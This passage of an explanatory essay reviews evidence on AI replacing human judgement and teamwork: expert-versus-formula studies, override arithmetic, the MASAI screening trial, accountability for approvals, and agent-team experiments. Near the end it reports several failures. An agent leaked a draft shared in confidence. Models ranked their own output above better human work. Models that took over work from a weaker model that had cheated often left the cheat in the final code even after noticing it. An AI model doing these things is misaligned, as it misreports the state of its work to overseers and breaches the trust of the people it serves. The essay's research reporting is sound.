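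The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. This makes it harder to fix the other weaknesses by having a model review its own drafts. Such a reviewer has a high f in the formula for accepted answers.

These results may soon be out of date. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained about 17 points in a month and OpenAI's gained nothing. Epoch also set the standard, and a less demanding employer might accept work that Epoch would send back.

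Even Epoch's tasks begin after someone has decided that an article or a graphic is worth making. To test whether a model can notice problems on its own, researchers would give it ordinary records with no question attached and check whether it flagged the problem that people later found in them. They would also have to count false alarms, because a model that flagged everything would never miss a problem.

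### Reasoning that nobody has followed

Alpöge released no readable version of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that an attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 50 years. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they mostly don't yet know why.

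For many purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. In 1976, Gary Miller showed that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's code proves that form too, so we now know the test is always right, and nobody had to understand the proof to establish this. Hales, who values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, would presumably count the proof as a full success.

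Mathematicians also relied on proofs they didn't understand long before AI wrote any. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof, but "had nothing" to say when Fortnow's supervisor asked for the intuition behind it. Fortnow only understood the result years later, while helping to write a different proof of it. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the proofs of some other well-known theorems and simply trusts them.

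But somebody understood those proofs and could tell others what the method was good for. The proof of VP ≠ VNP came with a paper, and within a day of its release Fortnow could describe how the proof works. It splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them with diagonalization, a technique complexity theorists know well. Fortnow could also judge that the method does not extend to the more famous question of whether P equals NP. Researchers choosing their next problem need judgements like this, which a checker's verdict doesn't provide.

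Checking proofs by hand probably also helped people understand them. In 2021, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate and clarify a complicated new proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People who spend years translating a proof line by line probably learn how it works, much as junior mariners learned from seniors who plotted on paper, and they lose that chance to learn when a machine does the translation.

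People can still come to understand an AI proof later, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to read, understand and rewrite the October proofs too, but thinks it will take time. AI can speed this up. Fortnow finds that Claude writes clearer versions of some of them and can help a reader who is stuck.

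How much the delay matters depends on whether people or machines choose what to work on next. As long as people choose the problems and judge which results are interesting, a proof that nobody has understood provides only part of what a human proof did. If machines learn to choose problems well, mathematics could advance without people understanding it, and the people who lose out would be those who want to know why a theorem is true.

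## Can a machine take over the decision?

Choosing which problem to work on next takes more than reasoning. Someone has to predict which line of work will succeed, judge how much success would be worth, and have the authority to commit people's time to it. Most decisions have these three parts. The doctor on the surgical ward predicts how likely the patient is to have an infection, weighs the harm of a needless antibiotic against the harm of waiting a day for the laboratory result, and gives an order that the nurses will act on and the doctor may have to answer for.

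Machines have the longest record on prediction, where researchers have been comparing simple formulas with experts for about a century.

### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to forecast which prisoners in Illinois would break their parole. He listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1 and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares his formula's forecasts with those of two prison psychiatrists. The formula's predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The formula did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction. It also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists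 classed some as uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* reports that the formulas did better in 63 of these studies and the experts in 8. The other 65 showed no real difference.

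These studies mostly deal with a narrow type of question. There are only a few possible outcomes, the facts are in a form that a formula can use, and the researcher judges success on average over many cases. Meehl thought open-ended questions still needed a clinician.

Recht argues that these conditions almost guarantee that the formula will win. Suppose that a share q of the men with a certain set of recorded facts go on to break parole, and that a forecaster gives all of them the same forecast p. If S is the penalty for a forecast once the outcome is known (1 for a violation, 0 for none), the average penalty is

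q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

The best forecast therefore depends only on q and how the penalty works. If the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is q itself, which a table of past cases estimates.

The argument proves a little less than Recht suggests. Nobody can beat q using only the recorded facts, but an expert may have noticed something that isn't in the record. The 136 studies were needed to show that what experts notice seldom makes up for their other weaknesses.

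One of those weaknesses is inconsistency. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It weighted the test results as the clinician did, but applied those weights consistently. Language models may lack some of this advantage, since rewording a question can change their answers.

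### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgement, had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of forecasts that turned out to be almost worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. The two expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

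They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, and when researchers asked them about particular cases, they identified cues that were not yet in the medical literature. People who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead fail the first condition, however experienced they are.

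People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback, so feeling confident is poor evidence of being right. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the checks spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

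Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do clearly better than people in two situations. When cues are weak, a formula can find them and use them consistently. When the environment is highly predictable, a formula avoids the occasional lapses of attention that make people fail. But a formula needs a good list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, and conditions that stay much the same. A bank deciding on personal loans has all of these, while a board deciding whether to merge two hospitals has hardly any. The long record in favour of formulas is therefore little help in judging whether a machine should make the board's decision.

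### When a person should overrule the machine

Meehl's best-known exception concerns a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula would predict a visit this Friday, but anyone who knows that Glotz has just broken a leg would predict the opposite. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things. But he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they said a case was different, and to ignore them if the formula still did better.

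Unusual facts that should override a prediction, such as a patient's broken leg, were a bigger problem for formulas in 1954 than they are for AI now. A formula could use only facts that someone had coded for it, whereas a language model can read the doctor's note about the plaster cast. The model still cannot use what nobody has recorded, such as the look in a patient's eyes that worries a nurse.

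A simple example shows how hard it is to overrule a good model usefully. Suppose that a model chooses between two options in 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A person reviews them all and overrules the model in 15. In 6 of these the model was wrong, so the person corrects an error. In the other 9 it was right, so the person spoils a right answer. The number of errors becomes

10 − 6 + 9 = 13.

The reviewer has some skill at spotting errors, because overruling 15 cases at random would have corrected only 1.5 errors on average. But the overruling still made the results worse. With two options and equally serious errors, overruling helps only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases, and here it was wrong in 40%. With more than two options the requirement is stricter, because the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

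The quality of the model matters as well as the skill of the reviewer. Let e be the model's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The review reduces errors if

h · e > f · (1 − e).

In the example h is 60% and f is 10%. If the same reviewer worked with better and worse models, the results per 100 cases would be:

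| Model's errors | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 10.6 |

The reviewer makes decisions more accurate if the model is wrong more than about 14% of the time, and less accurate if the model is better than that. Real reviewers would probably overrule a better model less often, which would reduce the harm. Still, a review step that helps at first can become harmful as the model improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

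An organisation could follow Meehl's advice and let people overrule the model only in the kinds of case where they have a good record of doing so. That record can be hard to compile. If a parole board overrules the model and keeps a man in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have broken his parole.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the 6 corrections caught emergencies the model had missed and the 9 spoiled answers were false alarms, a ward might well prefer the 13 errors with overruling to the 10 without it. If a correction has benefit B and a spoiled answer does harm C, overruling does more good than harm when the model was wrong in more than C/(B + C) of the overruled cases. If B is 20 times C, that threshold is one case in 21.

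### People and AI deciding together

Before generative AI became common, most experiments on shared decisions gave a person a model's recommendation and let the person choose. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

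People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19). That gain could have been due to chance, since it was based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

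It also mattered who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

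In the hotel-review task, participants who departed from the AI's answer introduced about 4 more errors per 100 answers than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected about 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

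Those experiments tested what is now an earlier generation of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis, restricted to generative AI and based almost entirely on different studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). If results follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 36th percentile of what the better party achieves alone.

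The second figure is less certain, because only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out 8 unusual ones reduced the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When a person and a model are about equally good, luck partly determines which scores higher. The researchers compare the combination with whichever scored higher, but an organisation has to choose before it knows the scores.

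AI agents did nearly all the work of the new analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models it covers are probably well behind those now in use.

The most useful new result is that, in the newer studies, combinations that assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance did better, both against people alone (p = .005) and against the better of the two (p = .031). In 2024, only three of the experiments had divided the work this way, too few to support a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. But it makes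 sense given the override example, since a person who handles a separate part of the work can't override the model's right answers.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

A Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI tested a division of labour with real patients. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In MASAI, software did part of the sorting and took over much of the second reader's role. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked:

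1. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI.
2. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
3. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
4. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were meant to read the images first and then switch on the marks, although they could see the risk score from the start.
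5. Radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. For the riskiest 1% their instructions were to recall her unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |

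Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI lowered the rate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer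 screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was also higher in the software's group, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Most of the increase came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them early may have helped. Others may never have caused harm, though the trial found no increase in the low-grade tumours most likely to be harmless. The results so far do not show whether fewer women will die.

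MASAI is strong evidence that software can replace much of radiologists' reading in a programme like this one. But most of the radiologists were experienced, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then went to the usual double reading, so a programme must keep enough radiologists to handle such cases. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

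The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software's results. An earlier Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower found that AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. If that is also true of newer software, keeping a radiologist in every reading would need a reason other than average accuracy.

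### Weighing the outcomes

A risk score doesn't tell a radiologist whom to recall. That also depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with frightening a healthy woman and putting her through more tests. If a missed cancer does harm M, a needless recall does harm F, and q is the probability of cancer, recalling her does less harm on average when

q > F / (F + M).

The risk threshold for recalling a woman is about 2% if a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, and nearly 5% if it is 20 times as bad. Two doctors who agree that a woman has a 3% risk of cancer can therefore disagree about recalling her without either being wrong about the facts.

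Recht calls this kind of dependence "metrical determinism", meaning that the best action follows mechanically once someone has chosen how to score the outcomes. Whoever chooses the score therefore makes much of the decision, perhaps years before the patient arrives and without thinking of it as a decision about patients. In MASAI, people chose the cut-offs that determined whether one or two readers read an examination, and the software applied them.

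Recht worries that a score leaves out things a good doctor or judge would consider, and that it serves the average person when the individual cares about their own case. For example, a woman who has had two painful biopsies for nothing may want to avoid a third more than the standard threshold allows for. A human reader who never meets her will miss this too. A language model could ask her, and might predict her answer quite well from what she has said before. Even if a machine can work out how she would weigh the outcomes, her preferences still count because the decision is about her body. That gives her a kind of authority that no one else gains by predicting her answer better.

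### Can only people be held responsible?

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in 2013 that only people are held responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. As a description of practice this is mostly right, although a court can also fine a company. It would be a much stronger claim that a machine could never be responsible. Whether that is true depends on what people want when they hold someone responsible:

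- *An explanation.* A machine can give one, but it may not describe what actually produced the decision. The same is sometimes true of people, since skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them.
- *Compensation.* This is largely a matter of law. A legislature could require an insured fund behind every AI system that makes certain decisions, and an injured person could claim from the fund without proving that anyone was careless.
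- *A change in behaviour.* A developer can retrain or withdraw a machine, which may prevent a repeat as well as disciplining an employee would.
- *A penalty that the wrongdoer feels.* A fine deters people because they want to keep their money. It would deter a machine only if the machine had something to lose and acted to protect it, so this is partly a question of what the machine is like. A fine on a company works because it reaches the people who own and run it, and a fine on an AI system would probably have to work in the same way.

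So the claim is partly about law and custom and partly about ability. Changing the law could get an injured patient compensated, but it couldn't by itself give a machine a reason to fear being sued.

Even if only people can be responsible, a person needn't make every decision. Recht mentions tax credits, where fixed thresholds of income and expenses determine who qualifies. No official has to weigh each case, but the legislators who wrote the rule can still answer for it. Similarly, the people who designed the procedure in MASAI, rather than the radiologists, chose which women would have only one reader, and they can defend that choice with the trial's results.

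The need for someone to be responsible also limits what can be delegated. To answer for a rule, someone must know roughly what it does, notice when it stops working and be able to stop it. Kahneman and Klein insist that people keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgement, partly because conditions change. Recht points out that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Even if a doctor signs each decision based on such a score, nobody is answering for the score itself.

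When an AI agent handles situations nobody listed in advance, the person who authorises it can't approve a rule for each one. But they can limit the kinds of decision it makes, and how much money it can commit or harm it can risk without approval. They are then responsible for those limits, much as a hospital is responsible for what it lets a junior doctor do unsupervised.

### When approval is still a decision

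Many organisations try to keep a person responsible by requiring someone to approve each of a model's recommendations. If a manager approves all 500 recommendations in a month, that record doesn't show whether the manager is deciding anything. The manager may have reviewed each one carefully and found no errors, or may not have read any of them.

Testing the manager with recommendations known to be wrong would help tell the two apart. If a reviewer catches a share h of errors, the chance of missing all n planted errors is (1 − h)ⁿ. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, so a manager who approves all five almost certainly catches fewer than 60%. An organisation could run the test on old cases with known outcomes, so that a wrong approval would hurt nobody.

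A manager who would approve anything has the formal authority, but the machine makes the prediction and applies the weights. The number of errors is the same as if the manager were absent. Even people who mean to check can end up approving without checking, because they come to rely on advice that is usually right. Others read every case carefully but can't refuse, because they have 20 seconds for each one or because their employer counts refusals against them. They aren't deciding in any useful sense either, though they may well be blamed for an accident.

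In MASAI, radiologists were instructed to read the images before switching on the marks, so they had a chance to form their own view. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false. That is still a decision, but a smaller one than judging the images from scratch, and the people who wrote the instruction share responsibility for it. Where an approver has no real chance to refuse, it would be more honest to drop the approval and name whoever authorised the system as the person who answers for its decisions.

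## Can a machine take the place of a teammate?

In the MASAI trial, the software scored each mammogram before a radiologist read it, so neither had to adjust to the other. Many jobs require teammates to adjust to each other as they work. A second pilot notices that the captain is overloaded and takes over the radio, and a nurse warns the next shift about a restless patient. A machine that did none of this could be a poor replacement for a teammate, even if it did the task itself better than a person.

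### What working together requires

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, say that activity is joint when the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then combine the halves are working in parallel, not jointly, so a machine that took over one half would hardly need to be a teammate.

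Their example of a simple team is a convoy. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going in the same direction, so he plans to follow her. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four requirements that the two drivers would have to meet:

- *An agreement to work together*, which is usually unspoken. Alice accepts that she will drive more slowly than she would alone, and each of them has to tell the other before dropping out.
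- *Common ground*, meaning the relevant knowledge and assumptions that they share. If a friend arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it, he may decide from her turns down side streets that she is lost, and stop following her.
- *Predictability*. Bob can't follow Alice if she darts through traffic or runs red lights.
- *Directability*, which means that each can change what the other is doing. If Bob flashes his headlights, Alice should slow down or pull over.

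Common ground lets people understand each other with few words. During one brain operation, a patient's heart slowed while the senior anaesthetist was out of the room. The resident treated it but overshot, and the heart was beating too fast when the senior returned. The senior looked at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat, and the resident replied that it was better than a slow one. The senior understood from this that there had been a worse problem, and the two could start looking for its cause.

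People also have to work to maintain common ground. Klein, Woods and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. Everyone had the same information, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had noticed the event, so the commander called to make sure. Such calls take time and interrupt people, so good teammates also judge when a message is worth sending.

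### Seeing what a machine is doing and redirecting it

Christoffersen and Woods argue that for a machine to work well with people, designers must make it observable and directable from the beginning, so that users can see what it is doing and redirect it. An off switch is not enough, because a crew that can only disconnect an autopilot has to fly the aircraft by hand to change anything.

Unlike a struggling colleague, an autopilot correcting for ice on one wing gives no early warning, which has contributed to several accidents. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. According to Klein, Woods and colleagues, such alarms tend to go off too early, and therefore too often, or too late to help. The same steering correction may be insignificant in gusty weather but important in calm air, and a fixed threshold doesn't allow for this difference as a human pilot would before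 saying anything.

Making a machine more capable can make it harder to work with. If it keeps adapting to its operator's habits, the operator can no longer predict it and may become reluctant to adapt in return. In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable machine that could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make with one another. They thought some future agents might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking words too literally and missing nuance.

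Language models have since removed part of the obstacle, because they can describe a difficulty in ordinary words and accept a correction halfway through a job. But to report a problem to the right person, a model must detect the problem and identify who needs to hear about it.

### A better player and a worse team

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Bruce Kogut and Patryk Perkowski tested what happens when a machine that is better at the task replaces one member of a pair. In their experiment, *Super Mario Meets AI*, players fetched ingredients for a recipe in a video game. Kogut described it to Harvard Business Review in *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024).

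The researchers had 110 pairs play 12 rounds. Two pairs shared each screen, and all four players had to avoid running into one another. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some pairs. Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients a round and people collected 6.4. If the players' scores added up, replacing a person with the AI should have raised a pair's total by about 9%, from 12.8 to 13.9. Instead, pairs with an AI player collected 8% less than unchanged pairs in the first round after the switch. The gap was half as large over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last.

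The harm was temporary, but even in the last round, pairs with a clearly better player only matched pairs without one. The experiment stopped there, so more practice might have changed that. Two players' solo scores also may not add up to their score as a pair, because players get in each other's way.

Weak players lost the most from having an AI partner, while the most skilled did slightly better with one. The neighbouring pairs, which had kept both members, also did worse in the first round, and their losses made up half of the total. Comparing players' scores before and after the switch in only the pairs that changed would have missed the neighbours' losses.

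Kogut attributes the drop to lower motivation, effort and trust. In surveys, 84% of participants preferred their human partner, even though the whole team earned a bonus for playing well. But the comparison pairs kept their original members, so some of the drop may come from getting any new partner. Kogut says only the AI player disrupted the neighbours as well. To separate the two causes cleanly, the study would need pairs in which a new person as good as the AI took over.

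### Colleagues in office work

Machines have done much better in office experiments. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues circulated in 2025 and published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a day developing solutions to real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

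People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. They also covered more of what a colleague would have contributed. Without AI, researchers favoured technical solutions and commercial staff favoured commercial ones, but both groups proposed more balanced solutions with AI. The AI improved people's ideas more than it helped them choose between ideas.

One person with AI may therefore be a reasonable substitute for two people when a company wants a good proposal by the end of the day. However, the experiment ended with the proposal, so it did not measure any later benefits of working together. For example, a researcher who has argued with someone from marketing may know, months later, whom to call and what marketing will object to.

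Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the machine a more active role. They assigned 2,234 people to work either with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could do almost everything a human partner could in the shared workspace, including sending messages, rewriting text and generating images, but only the person could submit an advertisement.

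Teams of one person and an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker than teams of two people. If only people count as workers, a person with an agent made about three quarters as many advertisements as two people did. The teams with an agent produced better text, but their images were worse and their advertisements were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. Overall, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

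Working with an agent also led participants to send 56% more messages but make 73% fewer direct edits to the text, because they told the agent what to change. A smaller share of their messages was social. Social conversation was associated with higher productivity in human pairs, but with lower productivity and poorer advertisements in pairs with an agent. Ju and Aral did not assign people to chat more or less, so the people who chatted with an agent may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the idea that friendly talk helps people coordinate but does little for work with an agent, which doesn't need encouragement.

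### Why the results differ

In the video game, each player had to predict the others from second to second, with no time to explain anything. Players presumably could not instruct the game's AI anyway. In the advertising and product experiments, the work stayed on the screen while people thought about it, so they could read what the AI had written, ask for something else and discard what they didn't like. Because the draft made the AI's work observable and the chat made the AI directable, the partners could manage with much less predictability and common ground.

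Real-time work also seems to discourage talking to a machine. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams with an AI teammate talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams, and suggested that this may have lowered their performance. In Ju and Aral's experiment, by contrast, people got the agent to do things by typing messages.

The experiments also differ in what each machine could contribute, which may explain part of the gap. A game character can fetch ingredients, while a language model can supply knowledge of both chemistry and marketing. An experimenter could test whether time matters by giving people the same AI partner and task, once with time to read and reply and once without.

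An equally important limitation is that the researchers measured output (proposals and advertisements), so the results provide little evidence about how people in a team treat one another once a machine joins.

### How people treat one another

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) compared teams that included an AI with all-human teams. According to *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026) by the consultant Scott Graffius, 16 teams of two students and an AI spent 18 minutes discussing, by text, a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. Another 17 teams of three students discussed it without AI. The AI wrote the most but added the least new information. Students working with it responded less to each other and reported less belonging and lower status than those in all-human teams. The more the AI dominated the conversation, the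 less valued the students felt.

The AI was a small model with a fixed personality and a limit of 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, per message. A quieter or more useful one might have done less harm. Students with an AI teammate also had only one other person to respond to, instead of two. Nixon and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring each student separately, but Graffius points out that conversations still work differently in smaller groups. The study also had no strong measure of how good the teams' decisions were, so a manager could not tell whether the social loss came with any practical gain.

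In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) ran two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed how people spoke to one another, what they paid attention to and how cohesive the group was. These changes appeared regardless of the AI's quality, so a better assistant might not remove them entirely.

These findings don't contradict the Procter & Gamble experiment, where people who used AI reported more positive emotions than people working alone. Working with an AI can feel better than working alone and still make two people in a group pay less attention to each other.

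### An agent in company teams

Members of laboratory teams usually haven't worked together before and won't again, so these teams can't show how well a machine works with habits that colleagues have built up over years. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that joined more than 20 real teams at a large technology company for five months. It had its own account, read the team's chats and documents, and could act without being asked, for example by scheduling a meeting or filing a software bug. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

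Some users found the agent very useful for summarising discussions and keeping track of projects, and one called it a "lifesaver". Most of the problems they described came from a lack of common ground. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It once mistook differences between successive versions of some documents for contradictions and left so many comments that developers spent a morning dealing with them. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody read. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it did not distinguish between people who belong to an organisation and those who do its daily repairs.

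The agent was better at counting messages than at interpreting them. When two people filled a 1,500-person channel with their conversation, the agent suggested that they move to a side thread, and a colleague thought it had handled this well. But when two colleagues were enjoying an argument, it offered to set up a meeting that neither had asked for, and they had to turn it down.

Keeping confidences was even harder for the agent. After one participant told the team that a poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft. The developers prevented it from using in the group chat anything it had been told privately. This stopped one kind of leak, but it also kept the agent from acting on private information without revealing it, as a good project manager does. Some people moved sensitive discussions about hiring to places where the agent couldn't read them, so their teams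 now had to think about where to talk.

It was also unclear who could give the agent orders. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Others called it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice", which is close to the novice that Klein, Woods and colleagues had imagined 22 years earlier. Several thought the agent should earn its independence gradually, as a new employee does.

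The interviews show how these problems arise but not how common they are, because Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. Some look fixable, since a team could mark old files as out of date or limit whom the agent may tag. Others depend on judgements that people also find difficult, such as whether a remark made in a small meeting is appropriate to repeat in a large one.

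### Teams made only of AI agents

Even if a company removed the people from a team to avoid these problems, the remaining agents would still have to share information, notice when another agent is having difficulty and check work that other agents have left behind. They would have some advantages, since agents don't need a sense of belonging and can read a colleague's entire history in seconds.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities in 19 models. Each of their 240 tasks puts a model in a small team with other models and one scripted teammate that causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or keeping quiet about an important fact. The researchers count a task only if the model can solve it alone when given all the facts, so that a failure is evidence about its teamwork.

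Every model passed most tasks when the scripted teammate behaved well. When the teammate caused a problem, scores fell by 20 to 47 percentage points. The five leading models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, did much better at some parts of teamwork than at others:

| Part of teamwork | Tests the leading models passed | When models of all kinds failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | 100% | Most had noticed the problem |
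| Resisting unsafe pressure | 96% | Most had noticed |
| Sharing and seeking information | 88% | Most had not noticed |
| Keeping the team on track | 83% | Most had noticed |
| Taking over another model's work | 81% | Most had noticed |
| Taking initiative | 73% | Most had not noticed |
| Bringing back an upset colleague | 45% | Most had not noticed |
| Holding firm in a conflict | 14% | Most had noticed |

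The lowest figure, from the conflict tests, is less bad than it sounds. In these tests, a model has to hold out for the division of resources with the highest joint value for both sides, while its teammate demands a different one and threatens to leave. The leading models usually gave in, but their agreements still had 95% of the best possible joint value. A model that gives up 5% of that value to keep its teammate from leaving may still be a good teammate.

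The failures of initiative are more familiar from ordinary workplaces. In one task, a model buying supplies for a university learns that a supplier's prices will rise by 9% on Monday, the day a colleague on leave has planned a large order. GPT-6 Astra looked through the team's queue, found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice four times and protected only its own orders. The reverse happened in a task about a surgery list, where Opus caught a colleague's mistake and Astra never looked. In an earlier round with six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When models did notice, they nearly always acted. Three of those models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day and 72% on a busy one, so, like people, they overlooked more when they had a lot to do.

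The leading models also did worse when they took over from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record, passing 81% of those tasks compared with 97% of the tasks they started themselves. On coding tasks, they failed 56 of 165 takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Often the model had pointed out that something was wrong but left the cheat in place.

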